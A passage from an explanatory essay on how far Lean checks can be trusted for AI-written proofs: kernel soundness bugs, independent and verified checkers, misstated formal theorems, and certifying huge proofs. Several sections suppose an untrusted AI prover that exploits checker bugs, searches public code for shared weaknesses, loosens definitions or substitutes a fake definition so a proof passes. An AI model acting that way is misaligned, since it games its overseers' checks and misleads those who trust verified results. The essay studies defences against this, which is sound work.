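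The discovery of two bugs within a week looks suspicious. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had simply become available.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to attack the kernel, and it found more mistakes. The table lists the Lean bugs by the date of the release that fixed them.

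| Fix released | Found by | Kind of error | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Stray variables in a definition | No effect on comparator |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Missing type check for nested types | Nanoda did not have this bug, but an old version accepted the proof because of another one; lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel |
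| August 10 | Selsam, with OpenAI's AI | Six mistakes, including some in the handling of variables, names and modules | Nanoda caught all six |
| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Stored answers about whether two terms are equal | Nanoda caught both false proofs |
| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | A faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
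| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | No effect on nanoda |

In the notes for the August 10 release, Lean (2026) classes three of the six mistakes as soundness bugs, which could lead to a false theorem, and one as a possible soundness issue. The August 21 notes from Lean (2026) describe a problem with GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean give wrong results in rare cases, and some official Linux releases of Lean included one of those versions. The developers switched to a newer version and, as a precaution, limited any single number in the kernel to 128 megabytes, enough for about 300 million digits.

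Ordinary source code does not trigger any of these bugs. Somebody has to construct the input deliberately, so the bugs give mathematicians little reason to doubt theorems they have proved themselves. According to the September 14 notes from Lean (2026), Selsam's last three bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source. An overseer checking an AI's proof is dealing with such a source. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

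The danger that an AI will attack the checker because that is easier than proving the theorem is still hypothetical. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had explicitly asked it to, though he had seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. Some stunts don't involve the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used an error in a function for cutting up text to get Lean's check marks next to a nonsense proof.

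How much assurance a Lean check gives after 2026 depends on how the soundness bugs got in and on whether a second checker would have stopped them. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, rejects as too simple the sceptical view that Lean has had one soundness bug, probably has others, and so provides very little assurance.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

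Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, responded to the Collatz disproof on July 30. He was careful not to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he complained that systems like Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel.

Unlike LCF-style systems such as Isabelle, systems that store proofs tend to have kernel rules for data types and recursive functions built in, and Paulson thinks these rules are the source of the bugs. Nested data types caused the Collatz bug, and he attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to how the kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

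The alternative is to assume very little and derive the rest. In set theory, for example, one operation turns a set X into the set containing 0 and the successor of every member of X, and the natural numbers can be defined as the smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged. Induction is then a theorem. If a property holds of 0, and holds of a number's successor whenever it holds of the number, then the set of numbers with the property must include every natural number. A kernel for set theory therefore needs no special rule for natural numbers, and a mistake in the derivation would make the derivation fail instead of letting in a false theorem.

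Paulson cites Bertrand Russell's comparison of assuming what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil. He admits that deriving it is grueling work, particularly for recursive functions, but Isabelle's developers did it. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 for people who care about soundness above all, and he calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate".

He also thinks stored proofs are a poor safeguard. He compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. The extra weight makes the main car break down, and then the spare won't start either.

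The diagnosis fits the Collatz bug well but some of the others less well, because deriving the natural numbers from set theory doesn't stop a counter from overflowing. A system can also store its proofs without having a large kernel. While working on a new checker, Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions obey the expected rules. This is the kind of derivation Paulson calls honest toil, done in a system that stores its proofs. According to the August 21 notes, the tool caught both of the false proofs based on stored answers about equality.

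### De Moura's case for checking somewhere else

After the Collatz disproof, some people suggested limiting the programs that users can run inside Lean, because only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, and such limits would stop neither. In his view, the kernel has to reject any bad definition by itself, in its own process.

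A stored proof lets the overseer check the file in a clean process on another machine, using a checker that shares no memory with the prover's code. In a plain LCF system, by contrast, the kernel and the prover's code run together, and only the programming language separates them. The July 22 bug was a real soundness bug, but a program had to share a process with the kernel to exploit it, so it could not make comparator accept an invalid proof.

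Paulson's approach should lead to fewer bugs, while de Moura's limits what a prover can do with the bugs that remain. An overseer would want both, but if she can have only one and doesn't trust the AI that produced the proof, separate rechecking seems the better choice, because a program that can overwrite a kernel's memory can compromise even a very small kernel.

### Has a second checker ever caught anything?

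Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of Selsam's first batch, and the later notes add the two false proofs based on stored equality answers. If Paulson meant that a second checker never rejects what the kernel wrongly accepts, his remark is now out of date.

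Slides from Lean (2026), published in June, state that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The summer's reports include no example of this happening with a proof that was submitted in good faith and that everyone had believed. In the reported cases, people were looking for bugs in the kernel, and nanoda's rejection showed them that the damage was limited.

That is weaker evidence against second checkers than it sounds. Ordinary proofs don't trigger these bugs, so the checkers should give the same result until somebody submits a proof designed to deceive them. Selsam's false proofs provided such a test, and the second checkers rejected most of them.

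### Two checkers that each miss one in a thousand

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in every 1,000 bad proofs. Out of a million bad proofs, checker A accepts 1,000. If checker B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B accepts about 1 in 1,000 of those, so about one bad proof passes both. The second checker helps less if it tends to accept the same bad proofs as the first.

The correct formula is

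P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

and the last factor need not be 1 in 1,000. If B is a copy of A, the factor is 1, all 1,000 bad proofs survive, and the second check was a waste of time. If B shares a tenth of A's blind spots, about 100 survive.

The Lean bugs give a very rough idea of the real figure. For eight confirmed or possible soundness bugs between July and September, the reports record whether nanoda had the same problem, and it did in one case. If each bug accounted for equally many bad proofs, the last factor would be about 1 in 8, and 125 bad proofs in a million would get past both checkers. The 125 is not a reliable estimate, because eight bugs is a tiny sample and they come from deliberate attacks. But the 1 in 8 would have to be more than 100 times too high for the true factor to be 1 in 1,000.

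There is more evidence in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean checkers on test files. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and 97 invalid proofs for them to reject. Nine of the checkers wrongly accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the *same* invalid proof, which concerns nested types. These six had accepted between two and six of the 97 each, so if their mistakes had been independent, the chance of all six accepting any particular proof would have been

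(2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) / 97⁶ ≈ 1 in 580 million.

Part of the explanation is that two of the six are versions of one program, and another two appear to be related. The rest is probably that some proofs are harder to judge than others. Programmers who have never seen each other's code may still make mistakes in the same tricky bookkeeping.

Official Lean, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected all 97 in the test set. The developers add known attacks to the tests and then fix the checkers, so a perfect score means only that a checker is free of the bugs those tests cover.

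Checkers with different names can also be closely related. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a program that started as a copy of nanoda and skips some comparisons to save time, so running it beside nanoda adds little assurance. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean had the Collatz bug, but Lean's developers believe it is free of the August bug that affected both the official kernel and nanoda, so even a closely related checker can occasionally help.

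### A prover that looks for the gap

So far the bad proofs have come along at random. A prover that is trying to get a false theorem accepted can make many attempts, and even the ideal rate of one in a million doesn't hold up well. With a million random attempts, the chance that at least one bad proof gets past both checkers is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and with three million attempts it is 95%.

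The source code of the official kernel and of nanoda is public, so a capable AI could study both and look for a weakness in each rather than guess at random. The risk from such a prover depends on whether any bad proof exists that passes both checkers and how much work it takes to find one, which the miss rate doesn't measure.

The Collatz disproof shows that the two bugs don't have to be related. Having a different team rewrite the checker in a different language makes shared bugs less likely, but a single proof can still exploit two separate ones.

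Extra checkers still make the attack harder. The prover needs a usable bug in every checker at the same time, and fixing any one of those bugs blocks the attack. De Moura draws this lesson from the Collatz case, where the attack needed two distinct bugs and depended on someone running an old version of nanoda. Since then, the public comparator website has run nanoda by default, and Lean's developers have followed its updates daily.

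### Checkers that come with a proof

Neither testing nor adding checkers can show that no such proof exists, but a proof about the checker can, under some assumptions. In October 2026, Lean's developers responded to the summer's bugs with a new command and two verified checkers, which de Moura described when Lean 4.35 came out.

The command `lake check` exports a project's proofs to a file and rechecks them with a stripped-down version of the official kernel, inside a sandbox that restricts access to the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and the new con-leche and con-ron. It adds a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, since an ordinary program might carry on and return a wrong answer.

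Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof, which assumes a consistent set theory, rules out programming mistakes like the missing type check that allowed the Collatz disproof. The verified program executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

People wanted con-leche because they had lost some confidence in Lean's official kernel, but that kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, which raises a worry about circularity. In principle, a bug in the kernel could have let through a bad consistency proof. Running other checkers on the proof reduces this risk. The Arena uses the con-leche project as one of its test files, and nanoda accepts it. Con-leche accepts it too, but that adds little, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof about itself.

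Someone must also read the theorem that Claude proved and decide whether it expresses what people want to know about con-leche. This is premise P2 applied to the checker. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean, partly to make their specifications easier to validate.

Con-leche's proof does not cover the compiler, the runtime that manages memory or the library for large numbers, so Breitner made con-ron to guard against bugs in them. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

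Con-leche and con-ron are a good pair even though they share their whole design. A shared design would normally make the second checker nearly worthless, but a proof covers this one, so the two only need to differ in the parts that the proof leaves out. In the Arena, neither accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs. Each rejected 94 and declined to judge the other three. They also declined six valid test files, and an overseer whose proof they decline has to rely on other checkers.

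Work on verifying lean4lean started earlier and has taken longer. Carneiro reported in *Lean4Lean* that his program could check all of Mathlib but ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. In August 2026, lean4lean's consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that finishing this part would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October he expected the verification to be complete within months, and in December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the underlying theory, though nobody had published it. Because lean4lean closely resembles the official kernel, it is a weak second opinion, but a proof about it would also tell people a lot about the official kernel's design.

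Several things must still be trusted. The operating system and the hardware have to work. Running five checkers on one machine won't help if a fault in either affects them all, so an important result is worth checking on a second machine. Aeneas has to represent Rust programs correctly. Most fundamentally, the set theory has to be consistent, and a proof that covers Lean's full logic has to assume more than ZFC, because of the equiconsistency result that Bresolin and Mamino recall. Still, the next bug is much more likely to be in the compiler.

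A more immediate problem, which de Moura acknowledges, is that the present way of running external checkers does not scale to very large projects. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, but the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million, and one project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on checkers that can recheck a project incrementally.

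## Whether the checked theorem is the claim that was meant

Even a perfect checker would not establish premise P2, because the formal statement might not mean what the overseer had in mind. Such mistakes are far more common than soundness bugs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started by Google DeepMind, of mathematical problems written in Lean. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) that on October 2, 2026, the collection contained 3,604 formal statements and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to misstated ones.

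### The specification gap

A specification gap is a difference between what the formal statement expresses and what the overseer wanted to know. Statement fidelity is narrower and requires only that the formal statement mean the same thing as the claim in words. According to Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, the two must have the same objects, the same quantifiers in the same order, the same hypotheses and the same conclusion, including every number in it. The statement and the claim must also share their presuppositions, so that every object the claim names exists. A faithful statement can still leave a specification gap if the claim in words didn't capture what the overseer wanted to know.

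Proving a formal statement doesn't show that it expresses the intended claim. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine an AI formalising "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writing "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts the proof that follows, and the theorem is true, but it is not the one that was meant. Adding a second formal statement to express that the first is faithful would not help. The claim in words is not an object in Lean, so somebody would have to translate it, and the same doubt would apply to that translation. At some point a person has to compare a formal text with what someone meant.

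If the checker works and the logic proves only truths, a false misstatement of the intended claim cannot pass the check, so the danger is a theorem that is true but differs from the intended claim.

### Small mistakes in short statements

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Buzzard's Xena post gives this version of it in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so an overseer who asked only for a proof would at worst never get one. If she had asked for a proof or a disproof, she could be misled, because setting a, b and c to 0 gives a valid disproof of the formal statement. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

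*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares three versions of the extreme value theorem, stated in words as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends. In each version below, K is compact and f is continuous on K.

```
(A)  if K is nonempty:   ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
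(B)                      ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
(C)  if K is nonempty:   ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Version A is the theorem that some point x has a value at least as large as every other. Version B is false because it omits the hypothesis that the set is nonempty, and the empty set is compact but contains no point x. The sentence in words also omits this hypothesis, which mathematicians assume without thinking, so a word-for-word translation produces B.

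Version C has the two quantifiers swapped. It requires only that for each y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y). Choosing x = y satisfies this, so the conclusion holds for every function on every set. For example, it holds for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where that function has no maximum. An overseer who received a proof of C would have a valid proof, but it would not show that the function has a maximum.

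Default values cause mistakes that are harder to see. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so library authors choose one for cases that mathematics leaves undefined. For example, the infimum of a set of natural numbers is its least element, but Lean returns 0 for the empty set.

A formal statement can mean the opposite of the sentence it was translated from. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let S be the set of counterexamples. In ordinary English, "the least member of S is below 1,000" means that the conjecture fails for some number below 1,000. The obvious Lean version uses the infimum of S, which is 0 if S is empty, so the statement is also true if there are no counterexamples. Since a quick search finds no counterexample below 1,000, the formal statement is true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

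### Statements with thousands of lines behind them

A Lean user can check the Fermat statement by reading it, because its few terms come from Mathlib and many people have examined them. Other statements use terms that somebody had to define specially.

One example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of sixteen families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a Lean statement of the theorem that fits on a slide. The statement is short because it only requires each such group to satisfy one of four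 predicates, and most of the content is in the definitions of those predicates.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 43.1 million lines long, that AI agents wrote in 24 days. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of them as crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. Those definitions belong to Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review. Humans control the roadmaps and can report problems, but the project asks them, on its page *TauCeti*, to leave the repairs to AIs. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

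The problem is worse for the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry. A proposed statement of it for Formal Conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

Mistakes in definitions on this scale can change what a theorem says. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public project that states the seven Millennium problems. A review in September 2026 found that the project's definition of a smooth projective variety, a kind of geometric object, imposed two incompatible conditions, which left every such variety without any complex points. This made the project's version of the Hodge conjecture vacuously true, which Buzzard proved in Lean. Fixing only that mistake would have made the statement false, because another definition allowed an essential map to be zero everywhere.

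The same review found that the project's version of P versus NP had counted every problem as one whose answers are quick to check. P ≠ NP is easy to prove under that definition, because there are problems that no computer can solve, quickly or slowly.

A definition can also include the conclusion. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) reports this in an audit of its own entries. In eleven of the twenty entries marked as narrower than the textbook claim, the textbook conclusion is one of the conditions in a definition, and the theorem only restates that condition. This is like defining a safe bridge as one that, among other things, never collapses, and then proving that safe bridges never collapse.

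Careful experts make mistakes in formal statements too. Browning and his colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements of the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed each one by hand. When they then had AI models search for errors, the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another 7 cases, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper gave an upper bound that involves the logarithm of a certain size. When the size is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the bound would require a positive number to be at most 0.

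### The proof as evidence about the statement

Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement of the classification of simple groups is that Axiom's code proves it. There is a good argument for this view, though it sounds circular because a proof of a statement can't show what the statement means.

The statement that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7 is a much smaller classification. If someone types 8 instead of 7, the theorem becomes false because 7 is missing from the list, so nobody can prove it. Similarly, if the definition of one sporadic simple group accidentally describes some other group, the real one is missing and the claim that the list is complete is false. Mathematicians already accept the classification from the proof on paper, so a proof of the formal version is good evidence that no group is missing.

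But some mistakes leave the small theorem true, such as adding 9 to the list or changing "below 10" to "below 6". The corresponding mistakes for groups are a definition that covers too much and a hypothesis that excludes groups it should include. If one of the 26 sporadic definitions applied to every simple group, the classification would follow in a few lines. It is hard to believe that this happened by accident and that Axiom's agents then wrote 43.1 million lines without noticing. A definition that covered fewer extra groups could easily go unnoticed.

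Buzzard's argument therefore works well against accidental errors that shorten the list, but much less well against errors that lengthen it. It also depends on the definitions not having been adjusted to suit the proof. An AI that writes both the definitions and the proof can loosen a definition whenever the proof gets stuck. This makes a proof easier to find without making the statement more faithful to the intended claim.

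For an open problem, the argument hardly works. Buzzard's proof of the defective Hodge statement was evidence that the statement was flawed, because the proof was so short that it suggested something was wrong with the definitions.

Short tests could check much of what the proof leaves open. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has that number. A proof that the library's definition gives a simple group with 7,920 elements would therefore show that the group is M₁₁. The same method works for the other 25 sporadic groups. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Carneiro called definitions of the form "the group which is simple and has order N" technically true but not helpful, though they would make excellent tests.

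Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved their sizes and simplicity. He also built several of the infinite families. Two of those families contain different groups of equal size, so he tells them apart by counting the kinds of elements that are their own inverses. Proving that each of his groups matches Tau Ceti's would be a useful check on both.

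### Why no translator can be faithful on every input

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen prove that one part of faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

Their example is a textbook that defines a number n as the least natural number for which a certain polynomial equation,

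p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0,

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark presupposes that n exists. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to translate the remark if n exists and to refuse if it doesn't. A translator that uses Lean's infimum avoids the question, because where no such n exists Lean supplies 0, and the proof goes through with r = 1.

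The difficulty of deciding whether n exists comes from a theorem about polynomial equations:

1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Nine unknowns are enough.
2. For that equation, the least n without a solution exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
3. Suppose an oracle could answer every halting question. One could then try inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If the program halts on every input, the search never ends.
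4. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method does better, so even with the oracle no program can always tell whether n exists.

The question becomes even harder when definitions have longer alternations of "for every" and "there is", and there is no highest level of difficulty. This is the precise meaning of the paper's informal claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

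The result rules out a translator that, for every possible text, returns either a faithful formal statement or a correct refusal. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", and it doesn't affect whether someone can check a particular statement. For example, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 for every n, so a reader can easily see that the number in the textbook doesn't exist. Human readers can't settle every such definition either, but this hasn't prevented people from doing mathematics.

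The result also depends on requiring the translator to refuse. The translator could instead write the presupposition into the statement: "there is a least n with this property, and for that n the identity holds". Anyone can write this without knowing whether it is true, and it meets Eigner and colleagues' requirements for a faithful statement. The prover then has to settle the undecidable question, and its failure to do so would mislead nobody. The overseer's problem is more ordinary than the one in the theorem, because she needs to know whether the single statement in front of her is the right one.

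### Ways to check a particular statement

The simplest precaution is to use definitions that many people have already examined, such as those in Mathlib. Human experts review Mathlib, and thousands of theorems depend on its basic definitions, so a mistake in one would probably have been noticed by now. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue for extending such libraries carefully, partly because many of the formal statements in OpenAI's October 2026 release differ from the accompanying papers. But Mathlib still lacks many definitions. Browning and colleagues rated the main theorems of 207 *Annals* papers and found that Mathlib had all the definitions needed to state about 40. For 30 others, writing the definitions would be a major research project.

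Somebody has to read any new definitions. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, finds that humans tend to notice quickly when a definition departs from its intended meaning, and that AI-written definitions and statements are more prone to such errors than human ones. Translating the formal statement back into plain words as literally as possible helps. Version C of the extreme value theorem becomes "for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large", which a mathematician would recognize as a different claim. But the translation can also be wrong, particularly if an AI that knows the intended claim does it. Reading is also slow, and people miss mistakes, as expert reviewers did with the 11 in the *Annals* statements.

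Test lemmas are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right, such as one that gives the size of M₁₁. Formal Conjectures includes 2,144 test statements, and the Millennium project now asks for a test with every change to a statement, to show that the new version has no trivial proof or refutation. A test that tries a = b = c = 0 would catch the Fermat mistake. But tests can only catch the kinds of errors that someone thought to test for.

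Automated provers can expose errors in formal statements that nobody anticipated. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the Formal Conjectures collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting its successes mainly reveals misstatements. This works because a surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is suspicious. It will work less well as AI systems solve more hard problems, since an unexpected proof will more often prove the intended claim.

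Another test is to change one hypothesis at a time and run the proof again. The extreme value theorem needs K to be compact. If the overseer deletes that hypothesis, the proof of version A breaks, as it should, but the proof of version C still works, which shows that something is wrong. In other cases, a proof that still works may not indicate an error, because authors sometimes include hypotheses that their theorems don't need. And if a proof breaks, the theorem might still be true without the hypothesis, because a different proof might work.

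### Comparing two formal statements

Independent restatement means that a second person or system formalises the claim from the original words, without seeing the first version, and someone then compares the two in Lean. This catches slips that only one of them made, but not a misreading they share. For example, two translators who both follow the usual wording of the extreme value theorem will both leave out "nonempty". Eigner and colleagues therefore hold that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a formalisation is faithful. That seems too strong, because agreement is some evidence against random slips, but it is a sensible rule for AI models that learned from the same texts. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean and that other AIs had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who went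 through one of the books and could not find a single accurate statement.

A Lean proof that the two statements are equivalent does not show that they mean the same thing. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each follows from the axioms alone. For example, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" is provably equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes", and versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are provably equivalent too.

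The remedy is to compare the conclusions or definitions within the theorems, rather than the theorems as a whole. Without their hypotheses, the conclusions of A and C don't agree for every set and every function, since they differ for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. For the simple groups, one can check whether two definitions of "sporadic" apply to exactly the same groups.

Automated checks try to make this kind of comparison on a large scale. They can't just match a statement against a model answer, because one claim may have several faithful versions in Lean, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out. In Mohammad and Sheikh's method, an AI lists some consequences that the claim should have and some that it shouldn't. An automated prover then tries for up to 30 seconds to derive each one from the formal statement. On their test set, the method caught 89.6% of the wrong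 statements and raised false alarms on 3% of the right ones. A language model asked to judge the statements directly caught 63.3% at the same false alarm rate.

Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful statement as provably equivalent to the intended claim, and by that definition version C would count as faithful to A. Their method can tell the two apart only because its 30-second limit is too short to prove the extreme value theorem from scratch. They expect stronger provers to reduce the false alarms, but a strong enough prover would derive every true consequence from any statement, and the method would no longer detect misstatements that are true.

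One of Mohammad and Sheikh's own examples shows another weakness in the method. A theorem about groups states that if a structure-preserving map sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it never sends two different elements to the same element. The method passed an AI's formalisation of this theorem for monoids, which are like groups but needn't have inverses. The monoid version is false. The map that takes a pair of natural numbers to their sum sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the difference as a harmless convention that no proof could detect. A separate test that compares vocabulary did flag the mismatch between "monoid" and "group".

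Mohammad and Sheikh also found that one AI translator got 19.4% of its statements wrong. If the detection rates from their test set hold for such a translator, then out of 1,000 statements, the check would accept about 782 correct ones and about 20 of the 194 wrong ones. Roughly one accepted statement in 40 would be wrong, or one in 12 with the language model as judge. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using their method to decide which statements experts should read first.

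An overseer can also settle the formal statement before any prover starts. In the 2024 Zulip discussion of the simple groups classification, Johan Commelin, a Mathlib contributor, said that people should write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs. When mathematicians heard in 2026 of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial maps, Formal Conjectures already contained a formal statement of the problem, and a Lean proof against that statement confirmed the result. The prover could not adjust the definitions. The statement could still have been wrong, but only through an honest mistake, which is the kind that reading and testing are best at finding.

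## How large AI-written proofs are certified in practice

After an overseer settles on a formal statement, she still has to check whether the file she receives proves it (premise P3). If the proof is short, she can read it. In 2026, AI systems began producing proofs of more than ten million lines, and mathematicians needed a routine for checking them without reading them.

### Buzzard's four questions

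On November 12, 2026, Buzzard published such a routine on the Xena blog. It consists of four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in words? (P2)
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that formal statement? (P3)
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? (P1)

P4 is missing because these are theorems of pure mathematics. Compiling has no premise of its own because it only turns source code into a proof that a kernel can check. A successful build can still mislead people. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because a project can compile without errors even if Lean never processes that file.

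### The cost of compiling Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard found out how much work the second question can involve when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Compiling a Lean file runs the programs in it, and AI-written code could in theory delete all the files on his computer, so he tried to compile the proof in a sandbox. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled.

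Nobody suspects Anthropic of tampering with that machine. But whoever controls a computer controls what it displays, so an overseer with less reason to trust the prover would want to run the check on her own hardware.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. The proof contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's questions one by one and certified that the statement and the proof were both correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

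The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a definition of this statement, named `RiemannHypothesis`. In ordinary notation it reads:

```
For every complex number s:
  if ζ(s) = 0, and s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n,
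  then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, −2(n + 1) equals −2, −4, −6 and so on. The number 1 needs an exception because the zeta function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it a value.

The first question was much easier to answer because the definition already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the surrounding theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have hindered them. The classification of finite simple groups had none of these advantages, because its statement depends on thousands of lines of new AI-written definitions.

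There is also a way to check the result without relying on Mathlib's definition of zeta. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean development to obtain Robin's inequality:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every n above 5,040

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The inequality holds for n = 10,080, where the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878. It fails for n = 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the inequality holds for every n above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. A reader who doubts the Lean definition of zeta can therefore check the much simpler statement of Robin's inequality and rely on his published theorem to connect it to the Riemann hypothesis.

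### Comparing the statements

The type of Alpöge's main theorem, `RiemannHypothesis`, is only a name. A dishonest prover could define its own "zeta function" that equals 1 everywhere. This function has no zeros, so the corresponding hypothesis would be trivially true, and the final theorem could look the same.

To rule this out, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, then checked that the submitted theorem was the one in the challenge file. According to Lean's package index, Reservoir, a successful run also guarantees that the proof uses only permitted axioms, provided the kernel is correct and the submitted code can't escape the sandbox.

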